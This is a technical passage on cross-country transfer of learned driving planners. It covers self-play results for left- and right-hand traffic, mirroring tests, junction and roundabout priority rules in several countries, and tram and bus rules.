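The clone trained in Singapore reached its goal in only 55% of runs, even though it had learned from local drivers on the correct side of the road. So about 13 of the 45 to 52 points that NOMAD gained over the Boston clone make up for the change of city. The rest come from fixing weaknesses that a clone trained on 3,200 short recordings has even in the city where it was trained.

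### How self-play can teach the side of the road

A policy cannot learn which side of the road to drive on from a collision penalty alone. If every simulated car in Singapore kept right, they would pass each other just as safely as if they all kept left.

The starting positions and goals favour the left. The scenario generator places each car near the centre of a lane, facing along it, and puts the goal further on in a connected lane. A car has to come within two metres of the goal, and lanes are usually about three metres wide, so a car in the oncoming lane will usually miss it. Goals in the generated scenes are typically only 42 metres away, so the policy frequently gets information about which lane is correct.

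This seems to be enough even without a human example. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on Singapore's map, with no cloning and no penalty for departing from π⁰, it reached 99% success. Its realism levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. The difference was largest in how the cars accelerated and turned, so the Boston recordings mainly made the driving smoother.

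Self-play can also produce conventions that work only among copies of one policy. To check for this, Wang and colleagues let NOMAD control a single car while the other cars replayed the movements of real Singapore drivers and so kept left whatever the policy did. NOMAD succeeded less often than when it drove every car, but still far more often than the Boston clone did. NOMAD policies from separate training runs also drove together about as well as copies of one policy did.

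### Keeping left in Boston

Wang and colleagues illustrate frame by frame a run in which a clone trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, controlled four cars in Boston, where traffic keeps right. As the road curved, one car drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. A third car also drifted left, and by 6.1 seconds both it and the first car had left the road. Three of the four cars collided during the run, and none reached its goal. After NOMAD training on Boston's map, all four kept right through the curve and arrived without a collision.

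The same thing happened when the Boston clone drove in Singapore. On one street, two cars controlled by the clone approached each other, each correctly on the left. Both drifted to their right and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. If both had finished changing sides before they met, they would have passed safely in the wrong lanes.

A predictor with the same bias would forecast that an oncoming car in Singapore is about to cross into the ego vehicle's path. The planner might then brake or swerve for a car that is staying in its lane.

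These runs are illustrations, and the failure counts do not measure how common such driving is. The Boston clone failed in 57.7% of its Singapore runs. It failed after leaving the road in 36.0% of all runs, and ran out of time without leaving the road or hitting anything in 20.5%. Failures that involved a collision made up only 3.9% of runs. NOMAD cut these three rates to 0.9%, 6.5% and 0.7%.

Wrong-side driving may have been less rare than it first appeared, because a run counts as a success if the car reaches the goal, even after a collision. A typical Singapore test scene contains only three vehicles, about half of them moving, so a car in the oncoming lane often meets no other vehicle and can still succeed if it returns to its own lane in time to reach the goal.

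The realism score also does not measure direction of travel. It comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a benchmark for simulated traffic, and compares simulated with recorded driving on nine measures, including speed, distance to other vehicles and distance to the nearest road edge. On a symmetrical two-lane road, the middle of each lane is equally far from the nearest edge, so a car on the wrong side scores lower mainly when other traffic is near.

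### How much mirroring helps

For the mirror test, Wang and colleagues flipped the map and traffic of the test city and left the policy alone. In simulation, this amounts to the same thing as reflecting the policy's inputs and outputs. They also did the test in reverse, with a Singapore clone in Boston:

| Clone trained in | Tested in | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 55.77% | 0.7022 |
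| Boston | Singapore | 42.25% | 0.6795 |
| Boston | Singapore, mirrored | 43.96% | 0.6756 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 55.49% | 0.7011 |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.67% | 0.6585 |
| Singapore | Boston, mirrored | 38.20% | 0.6278 |

The Boston clone lost 13.52 points when it moved to Singapore, and mirroring recovered 1.71 of them:

(43.96 − 42.25) / (55.77 − 42.25) ≈ 13%.

For the Singapore clone in Boston, the share is

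(38.20 − 36.67) / (55.49 − 36.67) ≈ 8%.

Both calculations compare scores from different cities, which is only roughly valid because some cities are easier to score well in. Recorded human driving, rounded to the policy's grid, succeeds in 88.26% of the Singapore scenarios and 85.47% of the Boston ones. Without the rounding, its realism score is 0.858 in Singapore and 0.831 in Boston. The realism scores differ because they depend on the roads and on how much local drivers vary.

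Comparing two clones in the same city avoids this problem and gives nearly the same answer. In Singapore, the Boston clone trailed the local one by 13.24 points, and mirroring recovered 13% of that gap. In Boston, the Singapore clone trailed the local one by 19.10 points, and mirroring recovered 8%.

The true gains may be even smaller, or zero. If each of the 800 test scenarios counted as one independent trial, a success rate near 42% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, as large as the gain. The real uncertainty is probably lower, because most scenarios contain more than one car and the mirrored test reuses the same scenes. But realism fell in both directions after mirroring, including by 0.03 in Boston, which is odd if mirroring made the test city more like the city the model was trained in.

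Wang and colleagues conclude that the side of the road that traffic drives on cannot be the only reason why performance drops between cities. Their results support that conclusion but do not establish that the side matters little.

One possible explanation is that driving on the wrong side barely lowers the success and realism scores, so correcting it would do little to raise them. Another is that the clones were already weak. A planner that fails in 44% of runs in its own city can fail for many other reasons in a mirrored foreign one, and those failures may hide the benefit of driving on the familiar side.

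The flip may also have been imperfect. After reflecting each scene, Wang and colleagues reversed the stored direction of the road edges but not of the lanes, presumably because the order of the points along an edge indicates which side is road, and a reflection swaps the two sides. A mistake in a step like this would give the clone an input it had never encountered. A simple check would be to train a clone on mirrored Singapore and test it there. If the flip is correct, the clone should score about 55%, as the ordinary Singapore clone does in unmirrored Singapore.

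Running the Boston clone in a mirrored Boston would be the cleanest test of the effect of driving side alone. The streets, traffic density and drivers would be the same apart from the reflection, so any fall in performance would come from the change of side. Wang and colleagues ran only the Singapore clone in mirrored Boston.

The NOMAD paper also tests a move from Boston to Pittsburgh, which keeps the driving side the same. NOMAD improved on the Boston clone there by about as much as it did when the side changed, though the paper plots this result without giving exact figures. Like the mirror test, this suggests that most of what NOMAD fixes has to do with things other than the driving side, such as the shape of the roads and the flaws of cloning.

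### A policy trained only in right-hand traffic

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *TerraZero*, which describes a driving simulator and training method from the company Applied Intuition. The policies start from random weights and learn entirely by self-play, without copying human driving. The simulator takes its maps from recorded datasets and adds randomly placed cars, pedestrians, roadworks and traffic signals.

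To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different sets of maps:

- the Waymo Open Motion Dataset
- five synthetic towns from the CARLA simulator
- all four nuPlan cities
- the American nuPlan cities
- Las Vegas alone.

Only the set with all four nuPlan cities contains left-hand traffic. Each policy was then scored on the Waymo data and in each nuPlan city, without further training.

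In Singapore, the policy trained on the American cities had a realism score of 0.747. The policy trained on Singapore's maps as well scored 0.748, and the Waymo policy, trained only on right-hand traffic, scored 0.753. Each score comes from about 100 scenarios, so differences this small are not meaningful, but the scores suggest that training without left-hand maps did not greatly reduce realism.

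The scores depended far more on the test city than on the training maps. Averaged over the five policies, realism was 0.684 in Boston and 0.760 in Pittsburgh. Averaged over the test areas, the best and worst policies were only 0.011 apart. (These figures should not be set beside the realism scores for NOMAD, because the two groups used different versions of the benchmark and chose goals differently.)

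This realism score measures wrong-side driving no better than the one for NOMAD. Wu and colleagues also report a more informative safety score, which equals the lowest score from four checks: at-fault collisions, staying on the road surface, driving in the correct direction, and time to collision. For this test, the policy controlled only one car, and the others replayed recorded movements.

The five policies averaged 0.833 for safety in Singapore. Even if the one that had trained there scored a perfect 1, the other four must have averaged at least

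(5 × 0.833 − 1) / 4 ≈ 0.79.

The safety score is the lowest of the four checks, so the policies' average score for driving in the correct direction must also be at least 0.79. This rules out policies that usually kept right in Singapore. It is better evidence than the near-tie in realism, but the policies could still have occasionally driven into the oncoming lane.

The tests were also fairly easy. Each car began in its recorded position, already on the correct side, and the realism test lasted eight seconds. On a straight road, the policy only had to keep the car on that side. A turn is harder because the car has to choose which side of the new street to enter. In the Singapore scenarios that Wang and colleagues used for testing, only about one moving vehicle in six had to turn by more than 30 degrees. If the share was similar in the TerraZero tests, the 100 scenarios would have included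 few turns.

### Why the two results differ

The appendices to the two papers describe what each policy received and what it earned. The relevant differences are these:

| | NOMAD | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|
| Lane direction in the input | Probably | Yes |
| Penalty for driving against the lane | None | Yes, with a weight that varies by car |
| Starting point | Clone of human drivers | Random weights |
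| Penalty for departing from human driving | Yes | None |
| Randomized in training | Starting positions, speeds, traffic density, goals | Also vehicle size, handling, reward weights, signals, scripted road users |

For each of up to 200 nearby road segments, a TerraZero policy receives the sine and cosine of the segment's direction relative to the car. The NOMAD policy probably receives lane direction too. It uses 13 numbers for each of 200 road points, and Wang and colleagues do not list them. However, a similar input in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) consists of each point's position, size, orientation and type, which comes to 13 numbers if the type code has one entry for each of the seven types that the paper names. The flipping procedure for NOMAD also treats lanes as having an orientation. Having this input is therefore unlikely to explain the difference by itself,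 and a Boston clone could have received it without learning to rely on it.

**The penalty for wrong-way driving.** In TerraZero, a car loses α|θ| at every step, where θ is the angle in radians between its heading and the travel direction of the nearest lane. Each simulated car draws its weight α at random from between 0.00025 and 0.025, and the policy receives the weight as part of its input. For a car heading straight against its lane, θ is π. At ten steps a second and the highest weight, the penalty is

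10 × 0.025 × π ≈ 0.79 per second,

while reaching the goal earns 1. At the lowest weight, the penalty is only about 0.008 per second. A further term penalizes distance from the centre of the lane.

Wu and colleagues describe left-hand driving as emerging "without explicit supervision", which is fair in that no reward term specifies left or right. But the reward penalizes travel against the lane, and the input includes the lane's direction. A policy that uses the lane direction to avoid the penalty will keep left wherever the mapped lanes require it, even if it has trained only in Las Vegas.

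Wu and colleagues credit the randomized handling of the cars, combined with varying reward weights that the policy takes as input. Practising with cars that accelerate or steer more sharply seems unlikely to teach a policy to switch sides. The lane-direction penalty is a more direct explanation, but they did not train a policy without it, so the transfer study cannot separate the two explanations.

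In Boston, where traffic keeps right, a policy trained to imitate human drivers does no better by learning to follow the lane than by learning to keep right. Self-play puts a policy in situations that human recordings rarely contain, including driving in the wrong lane, where it can learn that doing so lowers its reward.

Wang and colleagues trained a Boston clone further by self-play in Boston, then tested it in Singapore. This clone, their closest equivalent to the TerraZero policy from the American cities, did better than the plain clone but much worse than NOMAD, which had done its self-play on Singapore's map. They take this to mean that self-play has to happen in the target city.

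Wu and colleagues' results suggest that conclusion is too general. The Boston self-play did not penalize driving against the lane, and a separate penalty discouraged the policy from departing from Boston habits. Any of several changes might have made the policy transfer better.

The Boston self-play used 3,200 recorded scenarios from one city. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), policies did about as well in new scenes as in practised ones once they had trained on 10,000 or more. This suggests that 3,200 scenarios may be too few for self-play to generalize fully, although the new scenes came from the same dataset, so the finding does not cover a change of driving side. A small number of maps may still be enough if cars start at random all over them. The TerraZero policy, trained that way on five synthetic towns, averaged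 0.720 for realism, slightly below the best score of 0.731.

Both kinds of policy receive the goal's position relative to the car, and the goal normally lies in a lane that runs the correct way. A policy that simply heads for the goal will therefore often end up on the correct side without using the lane direction. In TerraZero, 30% of the vehicles train with their goal hidden, which should reduce dependence on the goal's position, but Wu and colleagues do not report a Singapore test with hidden goals. If a developer moved such a policy to a planner that sets goals several turns away, the goal's position would help much less.

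Neither paper changes these factors one at a time. Training TerraZero on the American cities without the lane-direction penalty, and again with the lane directions removed from its input, would show how much of its success in Singapore depends on each. The best place to test the resulting policies would be a mirrored version of the training city, scoring each policy by the share of its distance driven in oncoming lanes. This test needs no new recordings, so a developer with maps only of cities with right-hand traffic could run it before sending a car to Singapore or London.

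## Priority at unsigned junctions and roundabouts

A planner that keeps to the correct side of the road still has to work out who goes first where two roads cross. Signs, signals or road markings settle this at busy junctions. Many quieter junctions have none of these, and the planner must treat their absence as a cue to apply a default rule, which varies by country.

### Reading a missing sign

In Britain and the United States, the give-way or stop sign at a junction usually faces the side road, so a driver on the main road who sees no sign can usually carry on. Germany also puts signs on its priority roads, so a driver who sees no sign must normally give way to traffic from the right. If a planner is trained to imitate Pittsburgh drivers, its training data will include many examples of carrying on past side streets with no sign facing the driver, and some of those moves would be violations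 in Aachen.

France has a warning sign for junctions where traffic from the right has priority. But the government's signing manual, *Instruction interministérielle sur la signalisation routière* (DSR/DGITM, 2019), generally makes the sign optional, so a planner can't conclude anything from the sign's absence.

Perception software can also miss a sign. Suppose that in a German district 30% of approaches have no sign, 40% have a priority sign and 30% have a yield or stop sign. If the software misses 2% of signs, it finds none on

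0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 31.4%

of approaches, and about 96% of those really have no sign. If it misses 10%, that share falls to 81%, and 8% of the approaches that seem to have no sign actually have a yield or stop sign. There, a planner that applies the default rule will give way to the right but pull out in front of traffic from the left.

In Germany's 30 km/h zones, authorities must in principle leave junctions to the default rule, so the sign at the edge of a zone is good evidence that the rule applies at every junction inside it. But the car may have passed that sign several streets earlier, so the model has to retain the information, as it would with the border signs planned for Washington, D.C.

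### Who goes first under each code

Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), give priority at crossroads and T-junctions to whoever comes from the right. A car emerging from a small side street can therefore have priority over one on the street that continues past it. Priority, yield and stop signs override the rule, and drivers coming off a field or forest track have to wait. A driver who crosses a dropped kerb to reach the carriageway must not endanger anyone on it. A dropped kerb a few centimetres high across the mouth of a side street can thus reverse the priority, and lane graphs rarely include kerb heights.

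France has the same default. The Connexion's *France's priorité à droite rule* translates the relevant article of the highway code, which requires the driver coming from the left to give way when two drivers approach from different roads. The Direction Départementale des Territoires de l'Allier's *Compétences pour la mise en priorité aux carrefours* (2015) assigns the decision about which junctions get signs to the prefect, the president of the departmental council or the mayor, sometimes jointly, depending on the class of the two roads and whether the junction is in a built-up area. A developer who wanted a full list of signed junctions in France might have to collect it from many offices.

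American codes give more weight to the order of arrival. In California, a driver approaching a junction must yield to any vehicle that has already entered it from another road. If two vehicles enter at the same time, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. At an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, drivers go in the order they stopped, and the same rule settles ties. In Massachusetts, the driver on the left yields when two vehicles arrive at about the same instant, but the rule doesn't define "about" in seconds.

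Britain has no general priority rule for unsigned junctions, and the Highway Code warns drivers to look out for unmarked junctions, where nobody has priority. Australia's rules require drivers at an unsigned crossroads to give way to the right. At a T-junction, the driver on the road that ends gives way to traffic on the road that continues. In Japan, drivers give way to vehicles coming from the left, unless one of the roads is a priority road or is clearly wider. A planner in Japan therefore needs to compare road widths, which it can do from most maps, and needs a criterion for "clearly wider".

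International law contributes to this variety. Article 18 of the 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* requires drivers in countries with right-hand traffic to give way to vehicles from the right, with exceptions for dirt tracks, motorways and rail vehicles. Countries with left-hand traffic may regulate priority "as they see fit". When a member of the French parliament asked about making priority to the left the general rule, the government pointed out, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, that Article 18 requires priority to the right in the countries concerned. Australia and Japan have not joined the convention, but their opposite rules would both satisfy it.

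A German planner adapted to left-hand traffic by mirroring its inputs and outputs would give way correctly in Japan but incorrectly in Australia. Germany's rule is to give way to the right, which in right-hand traffic means to cars that cross the ego vehicle's path in the far half of the intersecting road. Mirroring turns this into giving way to the left, again to cars in the far half, which is Japan's rule. Australian drivers give way to the right, which in left-hand traffic means to cars in the near half.

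### Two cars at a crossroads

Suppose the ego vehicle and a car coming from its right approach an unsigned crossroads where the roads are equally wide. Both are travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, and intend to go straight on. The ego vehicle will reach the point where their paths cross one second before the other car.

| Place | Rule | Who must yield |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | Give way to the right | Ego vehicle |
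| Australia | Give way to the right | Ego vehicle |
| Japan | Give way to the left | Other car |
| California | First to enter goes first, and the driver on the left yields in a tie | Other car |
| Massachusetts | The driver on the left yields if both arrive at about the same instant | Ego vehicle, if one second counts as a tie |
| American all-way stop | Both stop, and the first to stop goes first | Other car |
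| Britain | No priority | Neither |

If both cars keep going, they just miss each other. A car 4.5 metres long has to travel 6.3 metres to clear the path of a car 1.8 metres wide, which takes 0.76 seconds at this speed. The other car is then 2 metres away. If the ego vehicle slows below about 23 km/h while crossing, the other car hits it.

The ego vehicle's planner also has to decide first whether to brake. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, either car needs 11.6 metres to stop, so it has to start about 1.4 seconds before it would reach the crossing point. The ego vehicle gets to that moment one second before the other car, so its planner can't wait to see whether the other driver brakes and depends on the predictor's forecast.

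The forecast will be wrong if the other driver follows a different rule from the one the model has learned:

| | Other driver expects to go first | Other driver expects to yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle expects to yield** | The other car goes, then the ego vehicle | Both wait |
| **Ego vehicle expects to go first** | Both go | The ego vehicle goes, then the other car |

At an unsigned junction in Aachen, a planner that has learned first-come order in America would go if it arrived a second before a car from its right. The German driver of that car would also go, because traffic from the right has priority in Germany. If the ego vehicle followed the German rule and an American visitor were driving the other car, both might wait.

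An error in only one module may do little harm here. If the planner wrongly gives its own car priority but the predictor correctly forecasts that the German driver will go, the planner will still brake, provided it is designed to avoid collisions. If only the predictor is wrong, a planner that follows the German rule waits anyway. The danger arises when both modules are wrong at once, which is likely if both were trained on the same American recordings.

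Drivers who wait for each other at an unsigned junction avoid a collision, but one of them still has to go first. The problem is worst when a car stands at each of the four approaches, because every driver then has to yield to the one on the right. German law requires a driver to give up priority when the traffic situation demands it, but the other driver may rely on this only after the two have come to an understanding. People reach one with a wave or a nod, which a planner working from tracked positions doesn't receive.

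When four cars meet at a junction and each has three possible exits, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of movements. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026) argues that decision rules alone scale badly for this reason. Its planner decides whether to wait or go as part of optimizing the path. That may help with the combinations, but such a planner still needs a source for the local priority rule.

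### How a priority rule appears in recordings

Let Δ be the ego vehicle's lead in seconds, which is 1 in the example. In recordings of many such encounters, the rule would appear as a threshold value of Δ above which drivers in the ego vehicle's position usually go first.

In Germany, drivers may cross ahead of a car from the right if this neither endangers nor seriously hinders it. If they leave a two-second margin on top of the 0.76 seconds needed to clear the other car's path, the threshold for going first is a lead of about 2.8 seconds. In Japan, where the ego vehicle has priority over a car from the right, the threshold would be about −2.8 seconds, so it would give way only if the other car were at least that far ahead. At an American all-way stop, the threshold is close to zero. As with turning on red, a model trained on pooled data would learn a rough average of these thresholds.

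These values are rough, but they indicate which recordings are informative. When the cars are more than about three seconds apart, the same one goes first under every code, so a model learns nothing about priority from those encounters. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) happens to use a three-second cut-off to decide when vehicles on crossing paths interact. It reports 13,375 interacting pairs in recordings of about 40,000 vehicles, including pairs with a wait of more than three seconds at a stop.

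First-come order is harder to learn than priority to the right in one respect. A model can identify the car on the right from a single moment, but it needs data from the last few seconds to determine which car stopped first. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset gives a predictor about one second of history for each forecast. If two cars have been standing at an all-way stop for four seconds, the input doesn't include which one stopped first. Even the drivers may not agree on the order. At two all-way stops that Zhan and colleagues filmed in the United States, drivers who arrived almost together negotiated by inching forward or even accelerating.

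### Roundabouts

Where traffic keeps right, cars in the ring of a roundabout approach each entry from the left. Under priority to the right, the ring traffic would have to stop for every car waiting to enter. When traffic is heavy, the ring can fill up until no car can leave. Most modern roundabouts therefore give priority to the cars already circulating, but in several countries this depends on the signs.

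According to the Bundestag's research service, German law has no general definition of a roundabout, and the ordinary priority rules apply in one unless signs change them. Circulating traffic has priority only if the entry has a yield sign with the round blue sign with circling arrows beneath it. Without these signs, entering drivers have priority because they come from the right.

In France, a circular junction counts as a roundabout only if specific signs announce it, as the transport ministry explained in its March 2009 reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 35777*. Drivers entering a signed roundabout must give way to those already on it. Without the signs, circulating drivers must give way to those entering, unless a stop sign or signal changes the priority. The best-known French junction where entering drivers have priority surrounds the Arc de Triomphe in Paris.

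France marks roundabouts with a triangular warning sign ahead and a yield sign at each entry, but the yield sign is optional in built-up areas. A planner at the entry to a roundabout in a French town may therefore have only the warning sign, some distance back, to indicate that circulating traffic has priority.

In left-hand traffic, circulating cars approach entering drivers from the right. Australia's rule for crossroads would already favour the circulating cars at roundabouts, and a separate rule explicitly gives them priority. Britain has no rule for unmarked crossroads, but at roundabouts drivers give priority to traffic from their right unless signs, markings or signals direct otherwise. Japan's priority to the left would favour entering cars, as priority to the right does in France. Since 2014 Japanese law has given circulating traffic priority, but only at rings that a sign designates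 as roundabouts.

Recordings of signed German roundabouts would fit several habits equally well. A model could learn to yield to cars already in the ring, to cars from the left, or wherever there is a yield sign. These habits lead to different moves elsewhere:

| Habit when entering | Signed roundabout in Australia | French town roundabout with only the warning sign | French ring without roundabout signs |
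|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to cars in the ring | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Yield to cars from the left | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Yield only at a yield sign | Correct, if the model recognizes the local sign | Wrong | Correct |

At the Arc de Triomphe, circulating cars give way to entering cars. A planner that has learned the opposite rule would wait to enter while circulating cars were trying to let it in. Once inside, it would expect entering cars to wait, and they would drive into its path.

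### Lanes and indicators

Roundabout rules also affect how well a predictor can guess where a car will leave. In Britain, a car's lane and signal, or lack of a signal, give a good deal of information about its exit before it enters. A driver taking the first exit normally approaches in the left lane and signals left. A driver going to the right or all the way around uses the right lane and signals right, then signals left after passing the exit before the one they want. A driver taking an exit in between doesn't normally signal on the approach.

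German traffic law, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, forbids drivers to indicate when entering a signed roundabout. They signal right when they leave. A predictor trained on British driving might predict that a German car approaching without a signal will go roughly straight on, when it could take any exit.

The usual recordings are little help in learning how drivers use indicators. *openDD* (Breuer, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2020) describes each road user's position, orientation, size, speed, acceleration and type at each moment, but not indicator use. *How Do Drivers Behave at Roundabouts in a Mixed Traffic?* (2023) says that rounD, another German dataset, includes information on how road users signal their intentions. But *Maneuver-based Anchor Trajectory Hypotheses at Roundabouts* (2021) lists only fields for motion, size and type in rounD, so a model would have to infer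 intentions from movement.

### The recordings behind prediction studies

Much of the public data on roundabouts comes from drones, which can record every vehicle without drivers noticing. *openDD* is by far the largest of these datasets, and all seven of its sites are in Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt, according to L3Pilot's *openDD* page. The German sites in rounD are in and around Aachen. Paschalidis, Solernou and colleagues (2022), who used rounD to evaluate driver models in a traffic simulator, note that most of its data come from a single four-armed roundabout. *Effect of roundabout design on the behavior of road users* (2023) describes Five Roundabouts, an Australian dataset of left-hand traffic that researchers recorded with laser scanners on parked vehicles.

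| Dataset | Roundabouts | Side | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 3 in the United States, 1 in Germany, 1 in China | Right | 6.1 hours, 10,479 vehicles |
| rounD | 3 in Germany | Right | 6 hours, 13,746 road users |
| openDD | 7 in Germany | Right | 62.7 hours, 84,774 road users |
| Five Roundabouts | 5 in Australia | Left | More than 23,000 vehicles |

INTERACTION is the only one of the four that covers several countries. Zhan and colleagues chose three roundabouts, one each in the United States, Germany and China, all with the same nominal rule that entering vehicles yield to those in the ring. Because the rule stays constant, researchers can use the data to compare driving cultures, but not to learn what happens when the rule changes.

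Even comparing driving cultures across these sites is difficult, because the amount of traffic differs. The American site has 965 vehicles in 41 minutes (about 24 a minute), the German one 1,083 in 55 (about 20) and the Chinese one 227 in 24 (about 9). Drivers have less reason to yield, or to force their way in, when the roundabout is nearly empty. The shape of a roundabout matters too. In openDD, average car speed ranges from 6.0 metres per second at one German site to 8.25 at another, a difference of more than a third within one country, so a similar difference between Germany and China would be weak evidence of a cultural difference.

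The other two roundabouts in INTERACTION are also American. One has stop signs at every entry. The other, a busy seven-way roundabout, has stop signs at six entries and a yield sign at the seventh. It supplies 72% of the roundabout vehicles in the dataset, so a model trained on the pooled roundabout data would learn mainly from this one unusual junction.

Several of the studies that Zhan and colleagues summarize used this seven-way roundabout. In one, a neural network predicted vehicle positions more accurately than three alternatives. Another compared three models of how drivers decide whether to go. A model based on cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge risks and gains, did better than one based on time to the conflict point. It did about as well as a neural network while using much less training data. These results suggest that models can learn who tends to go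 first at a particular roundabout. But they all come from one site, where a model can do well by learning how drivers behave at each entrance.

Some drivers in the same footage break the rule. In one sequence, a car enters the roundabout and forces a circulating car with the right of way to stop. A predictor has to allow for such drivers, as it does for those who turn illegally on red.

Trimming recorded paths can also remove evidence of yielding. *Maneuver-based Anchor Trajectory Hypotheses at Roundabouts* discards the parts of each path more than a vehicle's length outside the ring. A driver who brakes gently from 30 km/h to stop at the entry starts nearly 12 metres back, so most of the braking would fall outside the data. This is reasonable for predicting paths within the ring, but it removes much of the data on how drivers prepare to yield.

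### Has anyone isolated the priority rule?

There is less cross-country data for ordinary junctions than for roundabouts. All three of INTERACTION's junctions without signals are in the United States: two all-way stops and one where only the side approaches have stop signs. *The inD Dataset* (2019) introduced ten hours of recordings from four German intersections. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) describes all four as unsignalized, on roads in Aachen with a limit of 50 km/h. An unsignalized junction has no traffic lights but can still have yield or priority signs. The speed limit also means these sites are outside the 30 km/h zones where priority to the right is the norm. A researcher would have to check the signs at each site before using inD to study that rule.

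Training a model on American all-way stops and testing it on inD would change the country, the road layout, the traffic and probably the signs at once. If the model did worse, the cause would be as unclear as in the nuPlan comparisons between cities. As of 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that moves a learned predictor between two priority rules while keeping the road layout the same.

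Such an experiment could be done within one country. France has rings with and without roundabout signs, and Germany has similar crossroads with and without priority signs. Better still, a researcher could film one junction before and after the authorities put up a yield sign. The layout and most of the drivers would stay the same, so a change in the threshold Δ would be good evidence of the rule's effect. Training a model on the earlier recordings and testing it on the later ones would give something close to a pure rule shift, provided the model's input left out the new sign.

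In recent work, the question selection for GEODRIVE-BENCH comes closest to separating traffic rules from road geometry. Ma and colleagues kept each scene fixed and substituted other countries' traffic rules to check that each question depended on local rules. Together with basic quality checks, this reduced about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,800. However, the scenes for each of the six countries come from a different dataset, so a model's lower accuracy in one country could reflect its cameras and streets as well as its rules. The benchmark also mixes priority with other local rules, and its multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can judge a one-second gap in traffic.

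## Tram and bus priority

The right move near a tram or bus often depends on things the road layout doesn't show. A lane that is open to cars may close to them at 7:00. Drivers may pass a stopped tram slowly in Germany but must wait behind it in Melbourne, and a taxi may use a lane that is closed to an identical car without a taxi license. A planner therefore needs the vehicle class, the time, the state of the stop and the jurisdiction as inputs.

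### Passing a tram at a stop

Many trams run along the middle of the street, so their passengers have to cross a traffic lane to reach the pavement. The German regulations published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz allow drivers to pass a tram at its stop if they take care. While passengers are getting on or off, a driver passing on the right must keep to walking pace, leave enough room not to endanger them, and wait if necessary.

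Melbourne's rule is stricter. Drivers must stop behind the tram, wait until the doors close and pedestrians finish crossing, and then pass at 10 km/h, according to Transport Victoria's *Driving with trams*. The exception is a stop with a safety zone, a signed area that separates passengers from traffic. Drivers may pass to the left of the zone at a speed that is safe for anyone crossing.

| State of the stop | Germany | Melbourne, no safety zone |
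|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting on or off | Pass at walking pace, or wait if necessary | Wait behind the tram |
| Doors open, nobody getting on or off | Pass with care | Wait behind the tram |
| Doors closed, road clear | Pass with care | Pass at 10 km/h |

A German planner mirrored for left-hand traffic would still drive slowly past the tram's open doors on the left, between the tram and the pavement, even though Victorian law requires it to wait.

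The planner also needs to know whether the tram's doors are open. The usual list of tracked road users doesn't include door state, so the planner can't distinguish a tram with open doors from one waiting at a red light. It could infer that the doors are open when the first passenger steps into the road, but that may be too late to brake gently. A developer who doesn't trust the local rule could have the car wait behind every tram with open doors, which would satisfy both codes but cause some delay.

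### Trams in moving traffic

In Germany, a driver travelling along the tracks must let a tram through where possible. Drivers overtake trams on the right, and may pass on the left only on one-way carriageways or where the tracks lie too far to the right to allow this. A driver turning left may wait on the tracks only if this doesn't hold up a tram.

Turning drivers must also give way to trams running alongside them in the same direction, and to scheduled buses in marked bus lanes. A planner about to turn right across a bus lane must therefore check for buses coming from behind. A model that has learned to check only oncoming and crossing traffic would miss them.

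Trams are exempt from the German rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a zebra crossing. A predictor that treats trams like cars may forecast that a tram will brake for someone waiting at the kerb.

At Australian roundabouts, circulating cars normally have priority over entering ones. But in Victoria, drivers must give way to a tram moving into or through a roundabout. A planner that has correctly learned the rule for cars will drive into the path of an entering tram unless its input distinguishes trams from other vehicles.

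Melbourne also has two kinds of reserved track. A driver may enter a "tramway" only to avoid an obstacle. In a "tram lane", a driver may also overtake a cyclist or make a permitted right turn, for up to 50 metres. Two solid yellow lines or raised strips mark a tramway, and one solid yellow line marks a tram lane. Some tram lanes are reserved only on the days and at the times shown on their signs.

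### Hook turns

Traffic in Melbourne keeps left, so a car waiting in the middle of the road to turn right would block the tram tracks. At certain junctions, a sign reading "Right Turn from Left Only" requires drivers to make a hook turn to avoid delaying trams, as VicRoads' *Tourist and visitor information about road rules and driving in Victoria* explains.

Transport Victoria's *Hook turns* describes how to turn right from the left lane. The driver moves into the left lane, indicates right, and enters the junction along its far left side. The driver then waits, clear of the pedestrian crossings, until the lights for the road they want to enter turn green, and turns right once no vehicles are moving in the lane to their right.

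Turning right from the left lane conflicts at almost every step with what a planner would learn elsewhere. A route through the lane graph would normally put the car in the right lane for a right turn. If the map has no connection from the left lane to the street on the right, the planner can't represent the legal path. The driver starts the final part of the turn when the cross street's light turns green, and by then the light the driver originally faced has normally turned red. A planner that checks only that original light would remain stuck in the junction.

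Hook turns are also difficult for a predictor. A car that enters from the left lane and stops in the junction might look broken down, and its right indicator doesn't match its position. A predictor that hasn't learned about hook turns is likely to fail to predict that the car will set off across several lanes.

Cyclists must make a hook turn wherever a sign requires one, and may choose to make one at most other junctions. A predictor can therefore rule out hook turns by cars where there is no sign, but has to allow for them by bicycles.

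### When a bus pulls out

In Germany, drivers must let scheduled buses and school buses leave marked stops, waiting if necessary. Austria has a similar duty, but only in built-up areas. JUSLINE's *RS Lvwg 2021/1/4 LVwG 30.17-1621/2020* (2021) summarizes an Austrian ruling that the duty binds only vehicles behind the bus, not a car that has already drawn level with it. Britain's Highway Code only advises drivers to give buses priority when they can do so safely.

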